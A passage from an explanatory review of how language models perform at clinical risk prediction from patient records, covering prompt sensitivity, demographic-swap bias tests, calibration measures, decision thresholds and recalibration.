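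Lee and colleagues had more success with a model with only 9 billion parameters that returns a probability instead of writing an answer. It predicted deaths in the Boston hospital slightly better than XGBoost (0.93 compared with 0.90) but was worse at predicting which emergency patients would need admission (0.75 compared with 0.81). The researchers call these predictions zero-shot, but they had adapted the model using clinical notes from the same hospital's database. If those notes included any about the test patients, the model may have been trained on how their stays ended.

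Newer models may well do better than GPT-5, and the gap between its 0.81 and the best trained model's 0.94 shows room for improvement on that task. There may be much less room on others. A purpose-built score reaches only 0.69 when predicting liver stiffness from routine blood values, so those values may not contain much more information about it. In that case, better predictions would require a scan rather than a stronger language model.

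## How do examples, reasoning instructions and other wording change the results?

A prompt can change both how a model ranks patients by risk and how many it flags as positive. Suppose a model gives four patients risks of 20%, 45%, 60% and 90%, and a more alarming prompt raises these to 40%, 65%, 75% and 95%. The order stays the same, so AUROC does too. But at a threshold of 50%, the model now flags three patients instead of two. In several recent experiments, wording changed who was flagged much more than it changed the ranking.

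### Four prompts for the same 435 patients

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*. They used the records of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, from three hospitals in Taiwan. Of these patients, 86 died in hospital. Each record had 18 variables from the time of admission, mostly bedside findings such as pupil size, muscle power and coma scale scores rather than laboratory values.

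In March 2026, the researchers gave these records to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. They tried a zero-shot, a few-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt, and one that combined examples with chain-of-thought. For comparison, they used an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals.

The patient counts below are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities, so they may be off by one or two. The "balanced" threshold is the one at which sensitivity and specificity are about equal.

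| | AUROC | Flagged at 50% | Deaths among them | Balanced threshold | Flagged | Deaths among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 237 | 83 | 86% | 149 | 65 |
| Few-shot | 0.861 | 301 | 85 | 86% | 150 | 65 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.868 | 200 | 77 | 88% | 153 | 65 |
| Few-shot and chain-of-thought | 0.864 | 192 | 77 | 74% | 149 | 64 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 67 | 50 | 16% | 131 | 71 |

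The four prompts ranked patients about equally well, and all of them did worse than XGBoost. But at a threshold of 50%, their specificity ranged from 0.38 to 0.67. The zero-shot prompt flagged about 237 patients to find 83 of the deaths, and the few-shot prompt flagged about 301 to find 85. Adding examples therefore caught two more deaths but also produced about 62 more false alarms.

With a separate balanced threshold for each prompt, these differences almost disappear. Each prompt then flags about 150 patients and finds 64 or 65 of the deaths. (Kuo and colleagues say that they chose these thresholds with Youden's index, but that can't be right. For the zero-shot prompt, the index is 0.525 at 50% and only 0.516 at 86%.)

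The examples mostly pushed survivors' mid-range probabilities above 50%. The zero-shot and few-shot prompts have the same balanced threshold and flag almost the same number of patients at that threshold, so the top of the range barely changed.

Kuo and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3 to rank the 18 variables by importance. Its rankings correlated modestly (0.32 to 0.47) with the variables' measured contributions to XGBoost's predictions. For example, GPT-5.3 ranked the motor part of the coma scale highly, but the motor score contributed little to XGBoost's predictions. This may only mean that the eye-opening score, one of XGBoost's strongest predictors, already contained most of the same information. GPT-5.3's rankings also don't measure what influenced its own probabilities, since it wrote them on request.

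All of the solved examples in the study were patients who had died, so the few-shot results can't separate the effect of showing examples from the effect of showing only deaths. The researchers ran each prompt once, so some of the differences between prompts could be random variation. They also submitted the whole cohort as a single batch through the ChatGPT web page. GPT-5.3 could therefore compare patients with each other, and it may have written a short program to score every row instead of judging each patient.

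### The same kinds of prompt for head injuries

Tu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergency Mortality Risk in Traumatic Brain Injury*, tried the same four kinds of prompt with GPT-5 on emergency patients from the same hospital group. They had records of 18,249 adults with head injuries and tested on 30% of them, about 5,475 patients. The 12 variables included age, heart rate, pupil reflexes and a coma score.

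The few-shot prompt, again with only fatal examples, ranked patients about as well as a trained support vector machine (AUROC 0.919 versus 0.920). However, it missed many of the deaths at a threshold of 50%, and its balanced threshold was about 26%. The chain-of-thought prompt produced such low probabilities that its balanced threshold was about 6%, compared with 88% for the same kind of prompt in the haemorrhage study. It also had the lowest AUROC of the four, so here the wording affected the ranking as well as the probabilities.

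Part of the gap between 6% and 88% probably comes from the patients, since most people who reach an emergency department with a head injury survive. The studies also used different models. But even the direction of the effect differed between the studies. Examples of patients who died made GPT-5.3 flag many more haemorrhage patients, but they slightly lowered GPT-5's balanced threshold for head injuries, which suggests that its probabilities fell a little.

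Combining examples with reasoning instructions also had different effects on the two tasks. With head injuries, GPT-5 missed many deaths when given either one alone, but with both it identified nearly all the deaths and raised many false alarms. With haemorrhages, the combined prompt gave nearly the same results as reasoning instructions alone. Tu and colleagues ran each prompt five times and the results varied little, so chance is unlikely to explain them. A hospital evidently can't assume that a prompt that makes a model cautious on one task will do the same on another.

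### Solved examples

Examples in the prompt may change how many patients a model flags as ill, partly by suggesting how common the condition is. Maliha and Kabir tested GPT and Gemini on 15 people with heart disease and 15 without, using prompts with no examples and prompts with 5, 10 or 15 solved examples, divided about equally between ill and healthy patients. Without examples, Gemini flagged 25 of the 30 people, including 14 of the 15 who were ill. With 15 examples, it flagged 11, of whom 10 were ill. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, but it missed five ill patients instead of one. GPT flagged 23 people without examples, 14 of them ill, and 15 people with 15 examples, 11 of them ill.

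Balanced examples made both models flag fewer people, while examples that were all fatal cases made GPT-5.3 flag more. This fits the explanation, but the head-injury results don't, and a test of 30 people is very small. A direct test would keep the people being classified the same and change only the share of ill people among the examples.

The number of examples can matter too. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) tested several models on screening for early chronic kidney disease, using data from 284 adults in a district of Bangladesh, 112 of whom had the disease. They left out the kidney measurements that define the disease, which makes this a prediction task. They ran each test five times, each time with different random examples and a different test group of about 57 people, including 22 with the disease.

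These are the average results for Qwen3-8B:

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 examples | 0.867 | 87% | 76% |
| 8 examples | 0.877 | 51% | 92% |

(The specificities are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

Across the five runs, Qwen3-8B found 96 of 110 cases (87%) with four examples but only 56 (51%) with eight, even though AUROC improved slightly with the extra examples. Sensitivity rose again to 74% with 16 examples, so there was no steady trend.

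The choice of examples probably mattered as much as their number. With eight examples, the standard deviation across the five runs was 26 percentage points for sensitivity and about 0.03 for AUROC. In the study of small training groups, Bigan and Dufour found that changing the examples had little effect on AUROC, but the kidney results suggest that it can still have a large effect on which patients are flagged. GPT-4o-mini was more stable, with a balanced accuracy of around 0.80 for any number of examples.

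### Reasoning instructions and roles

Instructions to reason step by step clearly helped Qwen3-8B with medical calculations. There is much less evidence that such instructions help with predicting whether a patient will die, which involves no fixed calculation.

The broadest comparison is by Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*. They tested a plain question against four alternatives: chain-of-thought, self-reflection (asking the model to review its own answer), role-playing, and solved examples. Six models predicted seven outcomes for intensive-care patients in Boston:

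- death in hospital
- readmission within 30 days
- more than one stay in intensive care
- sepsis
- acute kidney injury
- a hospital stay of more than 14 days
- admission to intensive care within 12 hours

No prompting strategy was best in every comparison. Solved examples ranked first most often, but on the older of the two data sets they beat the plain question in only 18 of 42 AUROC comparisons (six models on seven outcomes). No strategy made the language models outperform the best of the trained models on any outcome.

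The largest improvements were on readmission. Solved examples raised Gemini 2 Pro's AUROC by 0.077, and chain-of-thought raised DeepSeek-R1's by 0.091. With the plain question, these models had scored worse than guessing on the older data set (0.48 and 0.43). The improvements would bring them to about 0.56 and 0.52, while logistic regression scored 0.73.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the models tended to give higher risks to the patients who were not readmitted. This may be because patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted, so some of the sickest patients would count as negatives. The prompt could also be the cause. The paper's sample prompt for readmission, in the layout used for the main results, contains the question "Will the patient die in hospital". Unless this is a misprint in the appendix, the models were predicting death in hospital instead of readmission.

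Assigning the model a role can also worsen its predictions. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-5 for CT Imaging*, a pilot study of mild head injury, ChatGPT-5 predicted injuries inside the skull best when told to work like a logistic regression and worst when told to act as an emergency physician.

Chain-of-thought prompting clearly worsened results in a much larger experiment. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models 18,714 short descriptions of emergency patients and asked for an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Each description listed vital signs, medicines and the main complaint. The researchers measured agreement with the hospital's own triage decisions using weighted Cohen's kappa.

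Step-by-step instructions lowered agreement for all five models. Kappa fell by 0.13 to 0.19 for three of them, from 0.60 to 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.44 to slightly below zero for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemini was correct for 17.8% of patients, about the same as if it had assigned everyone to level 1 (16.8%). The two drops to chance level are suspicious and may partly reflect errors in extracting the urgency level from longer replies. The smaller declines are more believable.

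### Telling the model which mistake is worse

A clinic that worries more about missed cases than false alarms might say so in the prompt. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use information about which errors matter more. They gave four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the records of 768 women from a public diabetes data set. Each record had eight fields, including age, glucose and insulin, and the models had to label the woman's risk as high or low.

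Without any mention of costs, the models labelled most people as high risk:

| | Women with diabetes labelled high | Women without diabetes labelled high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% |

This happened even though the models had information about risk. Liu and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as conventional models trained on the original data.

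Liu and colleagues then added a sentence on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. They worded it in three ways and tried 11 ratios, from a missed case being 20 times worse to a false alarm being 20 times worse. A model should lean more toward "high" as missed cases get worse and more toward "low" as false alarms do. When the ratio rose from 2 to 20, only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording shifted correctly for both kinds of mistake. These were the two larger models with the original wording.

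Both larger models failed this test when the researchers paraphrased the sentence. The original compared "the cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive. One paraphrase instead said that a missed diagnosis was a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". With that paraphrase, Qwen 2.5 32B moved toward "low" as the number increased. Even a statement that both mistakes were equally costly made all four models lean more toward "low". For Llama 3.1 70B, the median shift was large enough to turn a probability of 50% into 25%.

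The four models in this study are fairly old and had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, so newer models may do better. For these four, changing the decision threshold would reduce missed cases much more predictably than explaining the clinic's priorities in the prompt.

### Order, layout and language

Wang and colleagues compared five layouts for patient records: comma-separated rows, JSON (a nested list of names and values), LaTeX tables, template sentences and a narrative layout. The best layout depended on the model. GPT-o3-mini did best with comma-separated rows and Qwen3-235B with JSON. Gemini 2 Flash did best with the narrative layout, where its average AUROC was 0.051 higher than with comma-separated rows.

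Wang and colleagues tested only four models and conclude that large proprietary models perform best with rows, large open models with JSON and small models with narrative. Each of these categories contains just one or two models, so a hospital would do better to test the layouts on its own model than to rely on this pattern.

Kabir and Munira found larger differences in small models. They wrote each record either as a list ("Anemia: Yes") or as sentences, and the request either as a formal instruction or as a chat message. With the formal instruction and a short set of selected variables, Qwen3-8B had a zero-shot balanced accuracy of 0.78 for lists and 0.62 for sentences. With the list in a chat message, its score was 0.50, which a model could get by giving everyone the same answer. The model may still have been able to rank the patients, even if it flagged everyone or no one.

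The number of variables can change which layout works best. Given only the selected variables, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.77 with lists and 0.70 with sentences, but given all 24, it scored 0.70 with lists and 0.75 with sentences. Variables unrelated to the outcome can also do harm. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant variables to patient descriptions changed the models' hospitalisation risk scores, and that the first five had the largest effect.

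The evidence on field order is less direct. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites 2024 experiments in which reordering the input, or omitting the separators between its parts, lowered performance by up to 20%. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of general table tasks, found that shuffling columns harmed performance more than shuffling rows. Both results concern tables with many rows, where a model can match a value to the wrong column. This should be less of a problem for a single patient whose values are each labeled.

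*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a case in which reordering a prompt led a model to misread clinical features and give a false diagnosis. The *MMTU* results, however, suggest that newer models, especially reasoning models like GPT-5, are less sensitive to the choice between common table formats. Unlike these changes, leaving out units removes information, and it had a large effect on GPT-4's predictions in the COVID-19 experiment.

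Researchers have paid less attention to the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues used Chinese and English prompts, but the problems with their labels would make any difference between the languages hard to interpret. A cleaner test would translate the instruction and field names for a complete table row, keep the numbers the same, and report AUROC and the share of patients flagged.

### Changing only age, sex or ethnicity

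Researchers can check for demographic bias by changing only a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. This shows whether that detail affects the model's answer, but not whether it should affect the answer.

When a task applies a fixed rule, the rule determines whether changing a patient's age or sex should change the classification. The sample patient from the fibrosis study is 63 and has a FIB-4 of 2.89, which is in the high band. At age 40, the same blood results would give 1.83, so the classification should change to indeterminate. Changing the patient's sex should have no effect, because FIB-4 doesn't use it.

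*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar pair of examples. In the first, changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubles the loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In the second, the researchers asked a model for a small clinical change that would alter the answer to a question. The model changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman, but the answer stayed the same. An automated judge still gave the change full marks for plausibility because a 24-year-old woman is a realistic patient. That score doesn't measure whether the change should affect the answer.

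On a prediction task, medical evidence has to justify a model's use of age or sex. In Kabir and Munira's data, every participant aged 60 or over had kidney disease, so a model should respond to age. Men had 0.77 times the risk of women, but the 95% confidence interval (0.57 to 1.05) includes 1, which would mean equal risk. A large change in the prediction after swapping only the sex would be hard to defend with those data.

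Young and Matthews made a second version of each of 9,346 emergency patient cases, changing the sex and first name but keeping the age, complaint and vital signs the same. They also tested a prompt that removed the name, sex and age from both versions.

| | Urgency level changed: sex and name swapped | Urgency level changed: name, sex and age removed | Woman less urgent, for each case of man less urgent (swapped) |
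| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

When Young and Matthews gave Gemini the same 500 descriptions twice, the level changed in 0.4% of cases, and they compare the first column with this rate. They didn't repeat this check for the other models, but the second column can be used instead. With the name, sex and age removed, the two versions of each patient should be identical, so any difference between the answers is random variation. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, this variation is about as large as the effect of the swap, or larger. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore not evidence that it treats men and women differently.

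The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should favour men and women about equally. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356. When the prompt removed the demographic details, the two outcomes were equally common. DeepSeek therefore seems to have a bias against women here, even though its overall rate of change was the same with and without the details. Gemini's bias was smaller and disappeared when the researchers changed the sex but kept the original name.

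Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's fell only from 2.15 to 2.12. For Mistral, the instruction raised the share of pairs with different levels from 12.7% to 34.3%. Removing the demographic details reduced bias more, but it also removed age, which is a legitimate guide to urgency. DeepSeek's agreement with the hospital's triage decisions fell from 0.54 to 0.45, while Gemini's fell only slightly.

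*mFARM* (2025) includes a case in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its answer from "yes" to "no" when only the demographic details changed. In that test, the basic prompt gives only the patient's age, and the other versions add details such as "male" and "Hispanic". A single case can't show whether the sex, the ethnicity or simply the extra words changed the answer.

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) can separate the effects of sex and ethnicity because it uses 12 versions of each emergency patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. *DeVisE* (2025) changes vital signs as well as demographics in intensive-care notes. A more severe vital sign should raise the predicted risk of death, so this test can detect a model that gives every patient the same risk, which demographic swaps alone would miss.

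## Can the percentage that a model gives be read as a risk?

The percentage usually can't be read as a risk unless someone has checked it against patients with known outcomes and corrected it if necessary. When GPT-4 returns "Risk percentage = 55.9%", the number may help to rank patients even if far fewer than 56 in 100 such patients have the condition. But a doctor deciding whether to order a scan also needs to know how likely the condition is.

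### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives five patients a risk of 20% and another five a risk of 60%. If one patient in the first group and three in the second have the condition, the proportions match the predicted risks, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these ten patients.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group patients with similar stated risks and find the gap in each group between the average stated risk and the share who have the condition. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size, and here it is 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the rest:

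$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1 \times 0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 + 3 \times 0.4^2 + 2 \times 0.6^2}{10} = 0.20$$

Lower is better for both measures. A useful baseline for the Brier score is a forecast that gives every patient the same risk. If a share *p* of patients have the condition, giving everyone a risk of *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.24 in this example.

Doubling every patient's odds, meaning the risk divided by one minus the risk, changes the 20% to 33% and the 60% to 75%. The patients stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the risks are now wrong.

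| | Risks given | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated model | 20% and 60% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Same model, odds doubled | 33% and 75% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Constant forecast | 40% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE even though it can't tell patients apart, so a low ECE means little on its own. Ebrahim (2026) points out in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* that the ECE is also biased in small samples. In a group of ten patients who each have a true risk of 20%, the observed share will differ from 20% by nearly 10 percentage points on average, just by chance.

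### Good ranking with wrong risks

Real errors can be much larger than a doubling of the odds. The 9-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues tested for predicting hospital deaths had an AUROC of 0.93, but its average predicted risk was 31% when only 2.6% of the patients died. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system built on a language model, the uncorrected risks averaged 21%, while 6% of people developed diabetes within a year.

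Conventional models can have the same problem. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children that combines a language model with a conventional trained model. In Regensburg, the system's AUROC was 0.98, but the risks it gave were far too high. The published calibration figures imply that a stated risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 5%. At a second hospital, in Düsseldorf, the stated risks were too extreme: the actual risk was about 74% when the system gave 90%, and about 23% when it gave 10%.

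### Comparing language models with a constant forecast

Njei and colleagues took Brier scores of 0.12 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 as signs of good calibration in their liver study. About 20% of their patients had advanced fibrosis, so predicting a 20% risk for every patient would have scored 0.16. Both models did better, but ranking patients well also lowers the Brier score, so a low score alone doesn't show good calibration. If the model's outputs have a bell-shaped distribution, a perfectly calibrated model with GPT-4's AUROC of 0.91 would have a Brier score of about 0.09. GPT-4 may therefore be somewhat miscalibrated, although 162 patients are too few to be sure.

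The comparison is much less favourable in *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which asked three models for the risk of death or sepsis in intensive-care patients and gave them no solved examples. The table shows Brier scores, with the constant forecasts calculated from the event rates in the paper.

| Outcome and data set | Event rate | Constant forecast | GPT-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B |
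| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, P12 | 14.2% | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.309 |
| Sepsis, P19 | 4.0% | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.187 | 0.527 |
| Death, MIMIC-III | 13.2% | 0.115 | – | 0.174 | 0.484 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 13.4% | 0.116 | – | 0.161 | 0.262 |
| Death, eICU | 17.6% | 0.145 | – | 0.165 | 0.382 |

(Data-use rules prevented the researchers from sending the last three data sets to GPT-5.1.)

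Only GPT-5.1 beat the constant forecast, and only on one of its two tasks. On the same task, gpt-oss-120b ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but giving everyone a risk of 14% would have been more accurate than using its percentages. For sepsis, GPT-5.1's ECE was 0.16. Since only 4% of patients developed sepsis, most of that error must have come from risks that were too high.

GPT-5 did better in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). The models read intensive-care notes and answered 500 questions about what would happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.200 for a constant forecast. gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.199 despite an AUROC of 0.70, so its miscalibration cancelled out almost all the benefit of its ranking.

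These are the best results here for an uncorrected general model, but they come from free text instead of table rows. The events were also fairly common, occurring in about one question in four. A model that tends to give moderate risks will look better calibrated on such events than on rarer ones such as sepsis, at 4%.

### Stated confidence

Some prompts ask how confident the model is in its answer instead of how likely the condition is. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, tested such prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model. It had to say whether each of 300 hospital patients had acute kidney injury and give its confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers drew the patients from a group in which half had the condition. Two of the four prompts also included the five variables that most influenced a trained XGBoost model's prediction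 for that patient.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| Zero-shot with XGBoost's variables | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| Few-shot | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| Few-shot with XGBoost's variables | 75.3% | 0.939 |

Qwen's confidence depended on the prompt format and hardly at all on whether its answers were right. With the zero-shot prompt, it identified no cases of kidney injury, but its confidence was still 0.86. With the few-shot prompt, its confidence was about the same for patients whom XGBoost classified almost perfectly as for those who were difficult for XGBoost to classify.

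Dasula and colleagues then trained a separate model to estimate whether each of Qwen's few-shot answers was correct, based partly on how far Qwen and XGBoost agreed on which variables were important. This reduced the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080. A simpler version reached 0.043, but with an AUROC of 0.55 it separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than a constant forecast would. Both versions require a trained XGBoost model, which was itself more accurate than Qwen. Qwen was right and XGBoost wrong for only 9 of the 300 patients.

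### Why reasoning can make the risks more extreme

Researchers can avoid stated percentages by using the probabilities that a model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No", as Hegselmann and colleagues did. This works poorly if the model reasons first. Jang and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning for 3,228 patients in MIMIC-III. Gpt-oss-120b's probability for its preferred answer ranged from 50% to 100% without reasoning, but with reasoning it was at least 99.98% for every patient.

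The likely cause is that the reasoning often ends with a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", as it did in 72% of gpt-oss-120b's replies. The model then chooses the next word to match the verdict, so that word's probability no longer reflects how uncertain the medical evidence was. Asking the model to weigh the evidence for both survival and death slightly reduced the ECE, from 0.24 to 0.21, when the researchers estimated risk from the share of ten replies that predicted death.

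Percentages written in the reply avoid this problem but are coarse. When gpt-oss-120b answered without reasoning, seven values made up 75% of its stated risks, and 37% of patients received the most common value. Correcting the percentages afterwards cannot rank patients who received the same one.

### Survival estimates in cancer

GPT-5.6-Sol, from July 2026, is one of the newest models with published calibration results. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned cancer patients' structured records into short descriptions and asked for each patient's chance of being alive at each of 21 points over ten years. They tested five cancer types in each of two cohorts, one public and one from the Providence hospital network.

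GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates of survival time were often nearly as accurate as those of a model trained on the same variables. For lung cancer in the public cohort, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 years for the trained model. But GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients less accurately than the trained model in all ten groups, and it increasingly underestimated survival in later years.

GPT-5.6-Sol also failed a calibration test in all ten groups. If the predicted survival curves are right, about 10% of patients should die while their predicted chance of survival is above 90%, another 10% while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on. The trained model passed in six groups. The paper's discussion says that GPT-5.6-Sol was well calibrated for two of the Providence cancers, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for both. Some groups had thousands of patients, enough for the test to detect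 small errors, so a failure doesn't show how large the errors were.

### Trained models need checking too

Researchers never know a real patient's true risk, only whether the condition occurred. Ebrahim avoided this problem by simulating patients with known risks. The study, registered in October 2026 before the main run, compared three tabular foundation models, including the newest TabPFN, with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples. These methods show how hard calibration is even for models that learn from local patients, though none of them is a language model.

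With 3,000 training patients and a condition that affected 10% or 30% of them, logistic regression and two of the foundation models gave acceptably calibrated risks in 63% to 83% of the simulated samples. When the condition affected 3%, the share fell to 35% to 50%. Calibration counted as acceptable if the average predicted risk was close to the true average and the predicted risks were not much too extreme or much too moderate.

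The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did much worse, apparently because one default setting makes its probabilities more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, changing the setting from 0.9 to 1.0 raised its share of acceptable samples from 8–13% to 62–71%.

### Choosing a decision threshold

If the risks are calibrated, the decision threshold depends on the consequences of flagging a patient. Let *H* be the harm of a false alarm and *B* the benefit of a true detection. Flagging a patient with risk *p* has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit is larger when

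$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If finding a case of advanced fibrosis does nine times as much good as an unnecessary scan does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If flagged patients instead went straight to a liver biopsy, which can cause bleeding, the benefit might be only three times the harm, and the threshold would be 25%.

A threshold of 50% is right only if the harm of a false alarm equals the benefit of a correct flag, which would be a coincidence. It can also make a good model look useless when the outcome is uncommon. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026), a trained model predicted which users would seek help within a year, as 6% of them did. The model flagged almost nobody at a threshold of 50%. With the threshold lowered to 6%, it flagged most of the users who sought help but also raised many false alarms.

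Njei and colleagues chose their thresholds with Youden's index, which they describe as weighting false positives and false negatives equally. The index gives equal weight to the two error rates, but not to individual errors. With 32 ill patients and 130 healthy ones, a missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/32 and a false alarm lowers specificity by 1/130, so one missed case counts as much as about four false alarms. Using those weights in the formula gives a threshold of 32/162, or 20%, which is the share of patients who were ill. For a calibrated model, the threshold chosen with Youden's index is always about the prevalence, regardless of the disease or what happens to flagged patients.

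The best thresholds also provide a rough check on calibration. In the liver study, they should have been near 20% if the models were well calibrated, but they were 40.5% for GPT-4 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Patients given a 40% risk by GPT-4 may therefore have had a true risk closer to 20%. In the brain haemorrhage study, where 20% of patients died, the balanced thresholds were 74% to 88% for GPT-5.3 and 16% for the trained model.

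### When the condition is rarer

GPT-4's sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 86% came from a group in which about one person in five had advanced fibrosis. The condition is less common among adults in general. In the same national survey, Chen and colleagues found a liver stiffness of at least 8 kPa in 9% of adults and at least 10 kPa in 5%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, these would be the results for every 1,000 people tested:

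| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 168 | 112 | 60% |
| 9% | 76 | 127 | 37% |
| 5% | 42 | 133 | 24% |

Individual risks have to change too. When prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the odds of having the condition before any test fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 19. Multiplying each patient's odds by 4/19 corrects for this and turns a calibrated risk of 50% into 17%. This assumes that ill patients have similar blood results in both places, and that healthy patients do too.

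*ARMD-Predict* (2026) applies this kind of adjustment to a trained model that predicts antibiotic resistance. In a test where 40% of local infections were resistant, it reduced the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06 without changing the ranking. When the researchers held out one hospital at a time, the adjustment helped in 15 of 20 comparisons. But they used each hospital's actual resistance rate, so a hospital relying on last year's figures would probably gain less.

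### Telling the model about the setting

A language model could in principle make the same adjustment if the prompt describes where the patients come from. The closest test is by Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology quiz and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. With no context, the correct diagnosis was among the three for 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when they described a primary care clinic instead.

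Claude therefore shifted in the right direction, towards rarer or more common diseases. But the researchers didn't ask for probabilities, so the study can't show whether the shift was the right size. They also ran each prompt once, and the quiz prompt's gain for the single most likely diagnosis was not statistically significant.

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) reports a language model's probability estimates before and after a test result. For a patient with possible pneumonia, the model's median estimate was 72% before testing, when the reference range was 25% to 42%. It rose to 95% after a positive result and fell to 25% after a negative one. Going by these medians, the positive result multiplied the odds by about 7, while the reference values imply a factor of 2.6. The negative result divided the odds by about 8 instead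 of 3. The model started too high and gave the test too much weight in both directions. The clinicians started even higher, at 80%.

Researchers could test current models directly by presenting the same patients twice, once with a stated prevalence of 20% and once with 5%. The odds that the model gives each patient should fall to about a fifth. Until researchers do this, it's safer to adjust for prevalence outside the model.

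### Recalibrating on local patients

Recalibration corrects a model's risks using patients whose outcomes are known. The usual method, called Platt scaling or logistic recalibration, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = a + b \times \ln(\text{old odds})$$

Changing *a* raises or lowers all the risks, and setting *b* below 1 makes them less extreme. In the ten-patient example, *a* = −0.69 and *b* = 1 would undo the doubling of the odds. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients as long as *b* is positive, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

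Lee and colleagues found that recalibrating their model on 50 local patients was enough to reduce its ECE for hospital deaths from 0.29 to about 0.03. But the death rate was 2.6%, so predicting zero risk for every patient would have given an ECE of 0.026. The lowest ECE they report after recalibration is 0.007, still about a quarter of the death rate. A random sample of 50 such patients would contain only one or two deaths, so the number of events matters as much as the number of patients.

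Ebrahim's results suggest using more data for recalibration. In two real data sets where the event rate differed between the training and test populations, every model's risk estimates were badly wrong, and recalibrating on 500 local patients removed most of the error. For one stroke outcome, the average error fell from over 20 percentage points to about 2. But in simulations where TabPFN was already fairly well calibrated, recalibrating on 100 patients more than doubled its error, from 1.5 to 3.5 points. Even recalibrating on 500 patients slightly worsened calibration for most models trained on 3,000 patients from the same population.

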